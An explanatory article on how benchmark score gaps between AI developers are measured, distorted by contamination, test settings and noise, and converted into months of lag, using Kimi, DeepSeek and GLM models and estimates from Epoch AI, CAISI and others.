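# Benchmark gaps and real capability gaps between AI developers

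## What a benchmark gap measures and what can distort it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that evaluators give to different AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every model they release, and independent testing firms average many benchmarks into rankings. Journalists, customers and officials tend to treat the difference between two scores as the difference in capability between two companies. This is sometimes right, but a model can also gain points because its training data contained the questions, because the test set-up suited it, or by luck. Anything that distorts either model's score also affects the gap between them.

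On October 23, 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched a large language model called Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted the same day that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55 on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site made the fairly modest claim that the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". Parts of the Chinese press were less restrained. The title of 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) means roughly "K3.1 Pro, with one hand held back, still thrashes GPT-6 Astra", though the article's first subheading reads "Don't look only at the scores".

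Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index, with a different mix of tests. Kimi now scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra 57, which turned Kimi's 2-point lead into an 11-point deficit. Two tests account for about seven of those 11 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that carries 15% of the weight, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question exam with 10% of the weight, they scored 37% and 64%. The old index did not include Terminal-Bench-Science, but Moonshot's own launch table, reproduced in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), had already shown GPT-6 Astra 30 points ahead on that test.

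The launch-day ranking showed only that Moonshot's model averaged 2 points more than OpenAI's on one set of ten tests, run in one way. That result alone isn't enough to draw a conclusion about the two companies.

### How a model gets a score

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and system administration with 66 tasks, is a typical modern benchmark. A language model only produces text, so the evaluator runs it inside a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits that surround the model during a test. In the procedure described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the harness gives the model a task and access to a command line. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and this repeats for up to 500 steps. A separate program then runs the task's tests on the result, and the attempt counts as a pass only if every test passes. Artificial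 Analysis runs each task three times, for a total of 198 attempts. Kimi's score of 67.2%, reported in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), therefore means 133 passes.

Other benchmarks need a judge. For the exam questions in HLE-Diamond, a second language model decides whether an answer means the same as the official one. For the multi-week office projects in AA-Briefcase, judge models also compare two submissions and pick the better one. The evaluator turns the wins and losses into an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, and the index then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. An Intelligence Index score is a weighted average of these very different kinds of results.

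Small decisions about how to run and score a test change scores. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis failed any program in the coding test SciCode that took longer than 60 seconds to run. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds because correct but slow code was losing marks. For GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, the firm extracts the text and adds page images, whereas Surge AI, which built the test, sends the raw file and uses a different judge. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The research group Epoch AI found that its average over 16 runs of one benchmark, 0.55 give or take 0.03, disagreed with figures from elsewhere. It attributed the difference to settings but could not trace it further because evaluators often don't report which prompt they used or how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers.

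Effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, may be the setting that affects scores most. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 46 on the launch-day index at low effort and 53 at maximum. That seven-point difference is more than three times Kimi's lead over Astra.

Benchmarks also differ in who can see the questions. Anyone can download a public benchmark, including the people (and the web crawlers) who assemble training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the general argument that *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026)

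 itself frames as a loss of signal: the older a test and the wider its circulation, the less its total score reveals about a model's underlying quality. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions back. In version 5 such tests, or tests with withheld answers, make up 60% of the index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given them more weight in September "to prevent gaming".

Some private tests are more private than others, though. A closed model runs only on its developer's servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there to test it. Unless the developer has agreed not to keep them, the test is then semi-private, meaning that it is unpublished but some of the companies it ranks may know the questions. Evaluators can avoid this problem with downloadable models by running them on their own machines. Owners of private tests also tend to publish sample questions, and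 developers can learn the format from these without seeing the test itself.

### Score gap, capability gap, practical gap

The score gap is the difference between two models' results on a benchmark or index. Kimi led GPT-6 Astra by 2 points on one version of the index and trailed it by 11 on the next.

The capability gap is the difference in what the two models can do across a range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared them for. The range has to be stated because models improve unevenly. In Franzen's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, Kimi K3, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67%, while the score on CritPt, a test of research physics, rose from 23% to 25%. Moonshot built the new model by giving the old one much more post-training, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. That could have produced broad skill at working in a terminal,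 or skill at the kind of terminal task that benchmarks contain. Kimi also gained 15 points on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software workflows that Artificial Analysis runs on private tasks, which is some evidence of real improvement.

The practical gap is the difference users notice in finished work, reliability and cost, and it can change the order of the models again. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts the model's cost at $2.11 per index task, against $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. A customer with routine coding to do might therefore reasonably prefer Kimi, even going by the index on which it does worse, but a laboratory automating its data analysis probably should not. A small score gap can also accompany a very large practical one. Among the leaders on version 5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores only 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and costs about an eighth as much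 per task.

### Which developers the gap separates

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at a given date, and a trailing developer is one whose best model scores below that. Published comparisons usually compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones instead, or China with the United States. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported in April that the best open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, observes that much of the commentary on the two countries is about whether the gap is weeks or months.

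These divisions overlap but group companies differently. Amazon's Ergo is an open-weight model from a large American company, and EconoTimes reports that it reached the level of an earlier Anthropic model 177 days late. Meta's Muse Spark is also American, but closed, and no Meta model scored above 50 on version 5. Comparing countries groups both companies with the leaders, while comparing open and closed models groups Amazon with Moonshot and Meta with OpenAI. Trailing companies aren't always small either, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all build models, as Gul points out, and so does the food-delivery company Meituan.

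The evaluator's page labeled Kimi K3.1 Pro "proprietary" until November 4, when Moonshot posted the weights it had promised at launch. When version 5 came out, the gap between the top of the index and the best open-weight model was therefore 12 points counting Kimi, but 26 points counting only models already available to download.

### The parts of an observed gap

For any one benchmark, an observed gap has four parts:

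observed gap = true gap + difference in score inflation + difference in test conditions + noise

The true gap is the difference between the scores two models would get on fresh questions of the same kind, under the same suitable conditions. If the leader's true score is 70 and the follower's is 60, the true gap is 10 points. Inflation is the amount that preparation or reporting adds to a model's true score. One source of inflation is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them.

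| Points of inflation | Leader's score | Follower's score | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 for each | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| 2 for the leader, 8 for the follower | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| 8 for the leader, 2 for the follower | 78 | 62 | 16 |

Inflated scores distort the gap between two models only when one model's score is inflated more than the other's. If both gain five points, both look better than they are, but the gap stays the same. Unequal inflation can widen or narrow the gap, so evidence that a benchmark has leaked does not show that a gap on it is wrong without evidence of which model gained more. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), an audit of benchmark scores, gives some reason to expect unequal inflation. It found that models differ substantially in how much their results depend on cues linked to possible contamination.

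A stable ranking does not rule out distorted gaps between models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated model quality from thousands of benchmark scores, then dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The order of the models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the distances between them changed enough to shift Zhu's price index for AI services by 0.49 log points a year, when the index was falling by 0.73 log points a year. The leader likewise stays in first place in the third row of the table.

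Test conditions also affect the measured gap. If Artificial Analysis had run GPT-6 Astra only at low effort, Kimi's launch-day lead would have been 9 points instead of 2, with no change in either model. Moonshot's launch table has a related weakness because it combines results from the company's own tests with scores reported elsewhere, and the test conditions differed.

Noise matters most on benchmarks with few tasks. Kimi scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64%, a difference of about six attempts out of 198. If the 66 tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, a score of 67% has a standard error of roughly 3 to 6 points, depending on how consistently the model passes or fails each task on repeated attempts. Comparing two models on identical tasks usually reduces the error somewhat, because both tend to fail the hard ones, but a 3-point lead is still weak evidence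 that one model is better.

The formula is a simplification, and it fails near the top of a scale, because a model with a true score of 96 can gain at most four points, however much its developer prepares it. The formula's parts are also hard to separate using scores alone. On the older Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 9 points, 52% to 61%. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the same exam, it trailed by 31. With 1,000 questions, noise cannot explain a change of that size. The new selection of questions may measure a true gap that the old one missed, or Kimi's earlier score may have been more inflated, and the four scores are consistent with both explanations.

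### Who relies on these gaps

Developers and corporate buyers watch the Artificial Analysis rankings closely, according to VentureBeat, and AI companies quote benchmarks in their marketing. A buyer mostly needs to know how much the models differ in practice on its own kind of work, so an overall index is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist but poor for making the final choice.

Investors have more at stake in whether a lead will last, because a company can charge a premium only while customers cannot get similar work more cheaply elsewhere. They have reacted sharply before when a rival seemed to be catching up. Gul recalls that the Chinese developer DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025. If some developers' benchmark scores are more inflated than others', investors can lose money either by doubting a secure lead or by trusting a fragile one.

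Officials who control exports of advanced chips want to know whether the controls hold rivals back, so they need to know the true capability gap and how it changes over time. The wider policy argument is partly about cost. Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. That could happen even if the capability gap did not change.

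Security officials often need to know what a model can do more than how far it trails another. If a model can help an attacker break into a network, it matters little that a better one exists. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, one of the evaluator's security tests, and since November 4 anyone with enough hardware has been able to run the model outside Moonshot's control.

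## How score differences are turned into months

Public reports often express score gaps as a length of time. On May 1, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government testing office, estimated that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, using data through May 28, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Different benchmarks probably explain part of that disagreement, but the method of converting scores to months also matters. An analyst has to put all the models on a common scale, then choose a rule for deciding when the frontier was at the trailing model's current level. Reasonable choices at either step can change the answer by months.

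### Why percentage points mislead

A five-point gain on a test cuts a model's failures by a larger share when its starting score is higher. Improving from 50% to 55% cuts failures by a tenth, while improving from 90% to 95% cuts them by half. The odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, reflect this difference. They rise from 1 to about 1.2 in the first case and from 9 to 19 in the second.

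Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, works with odds for this reason. CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and uses the simplest version of the method, which has one parameter per task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time, and each further unit of θ multiplies its odds of success by e, about 2.7. The fitting procedure estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best reproduce a large grid of passes and fails (CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks).

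CAISI then stretches θ onto a more readable scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. That makes GPT-5.5's odds 3^(460/200), or about 12.5 times DeepSeek's, on any task. How large this looks in percentage points depends on how hard the tasks are:

| Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Score gap |
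|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 22% | 78% | 56 points |
| 5% | 40% | 35 points |

In the second row, multiplying the weaker model's odds of 1 to 1 by 12.5 gives 12.5 to 1, which is 12.5 successes in 13.5 attempts, or 93%. In the first row, the weaker model's odds are 19 to 1, so it already succeeds 95% of the time and the same multiplication adds less than five points. The gap peaks at 56 points on tasks of medium difficulty and shrinks again on very hard ones, where both models mostly fail.

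The first row describes a saturated benchmark, on which the leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. CAISI's suite included three mathematics contests, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished within three points of each other on all of them. Both scored 96% on one, PUMaC 2024. On a set of hacking challenges that neither model came close to finishing, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%. Someone who looked only at the mathematics would have concluded that DeepSeek had caught up. PUMaC has 55 problems, so a five-point lead would amount to fewer than three problems, and a mistake or two in the official answers could hide it.

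A test can also be so hard that it fails to distinguish between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, although GPT-2 was much better.

IRT handles saturation better than a plain average does. A task that a model solves 96% of the time provides only about a sixth as much information about the model's capability as one it solves half the time. The estimate therefore depends mostly on tests that models have not yet saturated, even though CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight. However, IRT assumes that a capability advantage multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, whether the task is a proof or a piece of software, while real models' advantages vary from task to task.

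### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

CAISI ran most of its tests itself, so its results have few missing scores. Published scores have more gaps, because developers rarely run new models on old tests and could not run old models on tests that did not exist yet. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores.

Their solution, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the overlaps. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show how far apart the models are. Given that distance, A's score on test 1 and B's on test 3 show how much harder one test is than the other, although no model took both. With enough overlaps, a chain of such comparisons can connect a 2023 model to a 2026 one. In practice the procedure estimates everything at once, using an equation close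 to CAISI's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. ECI needs a slope because it uses whole benchmark scores, and tasks vary much more in difficulty within some benchmarks than within others. CAISI instead uses results on individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on ECI should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, it should gain 47 points, from 25% to 72%.

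The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes models with only very high or very low scores. The units are arbitrary, as Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

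The procedure fits all the results together, so new data can change the scores of old models. In October 2025, Epoch scored OpenAI's o3 about 6 points below GPT-5. By May 2026, the gap was under 3 points. Neither model had changed, but Epoch had added results and had begun giving all of a model's effort settings a single score. Any lag that depends on o3's relative score would have changed too.

Ho and colleagues note that the index's weighting would in effect count a benchmark twice if someone split it arbitrarily into two halves. They accepted this because only total scores are available for many benchmarks, and requiring question-by-question results would have excluded those benchmarks.

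### From a score to a date

The quickest way to convert a score gap into time is to divide it by the rate of progress. On the scale Ho and colleagues used before Epoch rescaled it, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. That puts the tenth model a little over four months behind the first. Their range for the rate, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives a lag of roughly three and a half to just over five months.

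Frontier scores jump when companies release models, whereas dividing by an average assumes smooth progress. Epoch's May 2026 estimate uses the actual release dates instead. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the available open-weight model with the highest ECI score. It then looked back to the most recent day when the best model in the world at the time was not significantly better than that one, and counted the days in between as the lag. The lag averaged four months over the whole period.

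Epoch tested for significance by resampling its benchmark scores at random many times, allowing repeats, and refitting the index each time. If the open model beat the old frontier model in at least 5% of those refits, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

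Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on April 20 with a score of 151.60, shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5, at 150.00, had taken the lead on August 7, 2025. GPT-5.1 followed on November 13 but scored 149.71, so it did not move the frontier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did, on November 18, with 153.45. On December 11 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, at 153.72, along with a Pro version at 154.19. Nothing beat those until February 5, 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex reached 155.89. How old Kimi K2.6's level was on its release day depends on which of these models it counts as having matched:

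| Best frontier models that Kimi K2.6 counts as matching | Last day they led | Lag on April 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 only (strict rule) | November 17, 2025 | 154 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro as well | December 10, 2025 | 131 days |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro as well | February 4, 2026 | 75 days |

Under the strict rule, the lag is about five months. But Kimi K2.6 is less than 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro and less than 3 below GPT-5.2 Pro, so it might well beat either in one refit out of twenty. If it passes both, the lag is two and a half months, even though the capability estimate is the same in every row.

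A strict rule also lets tiny score differences change the lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, came out on April 7 with a score of 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. Under the strict rule, it had not matched GPT-5, so its lag goes back to the day before GPT-5 came out, 244 days earlier. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, the lag would have been 141 days. No benchmark can measure a difference of a tenth of a point, which is a good reason to allow some tolerance but doesn't establish how much.

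Epoch calculates the average gap in points directly, by subtracting the best open model's score from the best overall score on each day. The result is 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Converting 8 points to time at that pace gives a lag of about eight months, while Epoch estimated four months from the same data.

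### Looking back and looking forward

All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the frontier reached the level that a trailing model has just matched. A buyer deciding whether to wait for a cheap equivalent of today's best model needs the forward-looking lag, which is the time until somebody matches today's frontier. So does an official who wants to know how long a lead will last.

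The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current score. It equals the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier only if both sides advance steadily at the same speed. Suppose the frontier is 8 points ahead and has been rising by 1 point a month, so the backward-looking lag is eight months. The follower will reach today's frontier in eight months if it gains 1 point a month, in a year if it gains two-thirds of a point a month, and in four months if it gains 2 points a month. The lag is eight months in every case because it depends on the leader's past speed, not the follower's future speed. It can also mislead about trends. If the frontier doubles its pace and stays 8 points ahead, the lag eventually falls to four months, although the score gap hasn't narrowed.

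For older frontier models, the time until an open-weight model matched them is now known. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and, on Epoch's May 2026 scores, no open-weight model matched it until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, 286 days later. Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 after 256 days, yet the strict backward-looking lag on the day Kimi K2.6 came out was only 154 days. The forward count is 102 days longer because it starts when GPT-5 took the lead, while the backward count starts when GPT-5 lost it.

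The choice of starting date may also help explain why CAISI's figure was so much larger than Epoch's. CAISI described DeepSeek V4 Pro as performing similarly to GPT-5, "which was released about 8 months ago". On Epoch's own scores, counting from GPT-5's release gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of more than eight months too. The starting date can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI also fitted trend lines to the American and Chinese frontiers, and DeepSeek's model looked weaker on CAISI's non-public tests than on the tests DeepSeek selected.

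The time open-weight models will take to match today's frontier can't be measured yet, because none in the index had reached GPT-5.5's score of 158.22 by the end of Epoch's window. It can only be forecast, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line projection made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. Changes of pace are also hard to detect as they happen. On simulated data with no acceleration, the same researchers' detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time.

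### Which day to count from

Even a backward-looking lag has to be measured from a particular date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) published a set of lags on December 3 that illustrate this. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which, unlike the firm's Intelligence Index, keeps a common scale over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had at least matched its score.

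Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot posted the model's weights on November 4. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag is 52 days if measured to October 23, when Willison could already use the model through Moonshot's own service.

The right figure of the three depends on the question. The October figure suits a comparison of developers, because it measures how long Moonshot took to build a model as good as Fable 5.1 and put it on sale. The November figure suits anyone who wants to run the model on private hardware, or who worries about others doing so. The December figure describes the state of open-weight AI on an ordinary day. It will usually be the largest, because a lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until the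 next release. Lists of release-day lags, such as Raschka's (71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3), therefore understate the typical lag. Epoch avoids this by averaging over all days.

The choice of date hardly mattered for Amazon's Ergo, because its weights had been out for only two days on December 3. The gap was 175 days measured at release and 177 on December 3.

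The 93 days are also a poor guide to how long Kimi's successors will need to match the current leader. Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368 on December 3, 31 points above Kimi. Kimi was only 14 points above Ergo, and the frontier had taken 84 days to pass from Ergo's level to Kimi's. If Moonshot's next models improve at that rate, they will match Fable 5.2 in about six months, but there's no particular reason to expect that rate to hold.

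### Error in the scores and error in the months

Every step so far has treated scores as exact, except Epoch's resampling. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) observed that developers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance, and set out statistical methods for checking. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a percentage score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions.

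The formula understates the standard error when questions come in related groups. MGSM, one benchmark that Miller examined, consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each asked in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will probably misunderstand it in German too. Allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

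For two models tested on identical questions, Miller recommends taking the difference question by question:

error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their scores across questions. If the errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between the scores. Epoch does something similar when it compares two models within the same refit of the index. This matters because the index's intervals for single models are wide. Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which spans from slightly below GPT-5 to the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model in the index at the time. But the intervals of other recent models are stretched upward in much the same way, so much of the uncertainty presumably shifts all their scores together without changing the gaps between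 them.

CAISI gives the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a 95% margin of 28 points each. If the two errors are independent, the 460-point difference has a margin of about 40, and GPT-5.5's advantage in odds is between 10 and 16 times. That is fairly precise, but the margin widens quickly with less data. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American institutes jointly estimated the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They had only one benchmark of 41 tasks to put into the IRT calculation, and they warned that this made the model's interval larger than the others'.

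These errors carry over when score differences are converted to months. The frontier gained about one ECI point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a 3-point error in a trailing model's score shifts its estimated lag by roughly three months. If the frontier score stayed flat for a while and then jumped, a small error can have no effect on the lag or, as with GLM-5.1, a very large one.

Most methods credit a level to the first model whose score crossed it, which adds another bias. When there are many noisy scores, the first to cross tends to be one that overstates its model's ability. Suppose three models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the three will on average be 1.7 points too high. If scores rise one point a month, that dates the frontier's arrival at a level nearly two months too early and makes everyone who reaches it later look further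 behind. The best open-weight model is also the highest of several noisy scores, which makes the gap look smaller. The net effect depends on how many models each side enters and how noisy their scores are.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, ran into a clear case. A simple search for record-setting open-weight models in the Artificial Analysis index threw up Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, ahead of several that were stronger when it came out. All of them score near the bottom of today's harder tests, where the order is mostly noise, so yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand. That was sensible, but a lucky score at the top of the scale is much harder to recognize, because there is no settled opinion yet to check it against.

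One weakness of Epoch's 5% rule is that it favors trailing models that have taken fewer tests, because their scores are more uncertain. If two open-weight models had the same central score, the less thoroughly tested one could get a shorter lag. Requiring a 50% chance that the trailing model is better would avoid this problem and give a lag close to Epoch's strict figure of six months.

Resampling cannot reveal an error that all the data share. Epoch warns that it may tend to underestimate the lag, because open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

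### Recent estimates compared

Several groups estimated how far Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, lagged behind other models within weeks, which gives a rough check on how much the choice of scale matters. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found it level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On 70 narrow tests of hacking skill, the UK's AI Security Institute placed it closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). CAISI also matched it to Opus 4.6 on hacking, so the two institutes agree where they tested the same kind of skill. Across all these comparisons, the estimated lag ranges from 3.4 to six months.

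The estimated lag also depends on which developers are compared and how. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at 3.5 months in October 2025, averaging across score levels instead of days. It found a longer mean lag for China behind the United States, seven months since 2023, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that Meta, an American company, closed the open-weight gap for a time in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which didn't reduce China's lag. The rule for ties also differed, with the China estimate counting two models as equal only if they were within 1 point.

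| Source | Date | Scale | Lag | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | Open vs closed; average over score levels, statistical ties count as matched |
| Epoch AI | Data from 2023 on | ECI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | China vs US; average over days, scores within 1 point count as equal |
| CAISI | May 2026 | IRT, 16 benchmarks | About 8 months | China vs US; age of the comparable US model, with fitted trend lines |
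| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) | Open vs closed; average over days, better in 5% of refits counts as matched |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1 | 3.4 months | GLM-5.2 at release; first closed model to reach its score |
| CAISI | July 2026 | IRT | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 at release; age of the comparable US model |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Import AI | July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | Recent open models; age of closed models with similar results |
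| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at weights release, 93 on December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; first public closed model to reach its score |

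## The view that scores make trailing developers look closer than they are

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is one of the longer ones from 2026. CAISI based it partly on DeepSeek V4 Pro doing worse on non-public tests than on the ones DeepSeek had chosen. Many people who follow the field think this pattern is general. They believe trailing developers prepare harder for published benchmarks than frontier developers do, so their scores are more inflated and the gap looks smaller than it is.

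On this view, trailing developers have a stronger incentive to pursue high benchmark scores. A frontier developer already has customers who know what its model can do. A trailing developer has to persuade people to try its model, and a launch table that puts it level with OpenAI or Anthropic is an easy way to do that. Ihle (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, adds that large closed developers probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and focus relatively less on benchmark scores. Trailing developers can raise their scores this way without cheating. Benchmark builders like tasks with answers that a program can check, and developers like to train on such tasks too, so a company's training can come to resemble the benchmarks even if it never uses their questions.

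If this is right, a trailing developer's scores should fall further than a frontier developer's when both face questions they could not prepare for. The blogger gleech tested this in late 2025 using the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that has new questions every year. gleech used scores from Artificial Analysis to compare each model's results on the 2024 and 2025 exams. Human contestants did slightly better on the 2025 exam. Seven Chinese models lost an average of 13.7 points, or 21% of their earlier score, while twelve Western models lost an average of 4.5 points, or 10%. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on the 2024 exam, at 89.3% and 88.7%, but on the 2025 exam DeepSeek's model dropped to 76.0% and Google's only to 87.7%.

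This is weak evidence, even by gleech's own statistics. If the two groups did not really differ, chance would still produce a difference this large about one time in eleven. Scores from two other testers, GAIR and Vals, showed smaller differences (falls of 19% against 16%, and 11.2% against 10.8%), which gleech attributes to the many weak models in those samples. Results also varied a lot within the Chinese group, with Alibaba's Qwen3 losing 2 points and MiniMax's M1 losing 24. Some of the models were released after the 2025 questions, so a small fall could mean that a model generalizes well or that its developer had collected the new questions too. gleech still guessed that the true lag was more like 12 months, though people often put it at three.

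### DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026. In the launch table of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model looks close to the frontier. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing problems in real software, V4 scored 80.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. On the 17 benchmarks where the table has scores for both V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, V4 lost on ten, mostly by a few points, and won on six.

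DeepSeek itself judged V4's reasoning to be slightly below that of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and took this to suggest a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". In the company's unpublished internal test of agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was already five months old.

Some outside readers suspected the gap was larger. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) repeated the company's estimate of three to six months but added, "we think it feels further". Chris McGuire, one of three contributors to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), found the estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months and argued that export controls on chips were working.

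CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them based on the results. Two were held out, meaning developers could not download the questions. One was PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles.

| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | In DeepSeek's paper | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
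|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | Public | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | Private | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Public | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Public | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
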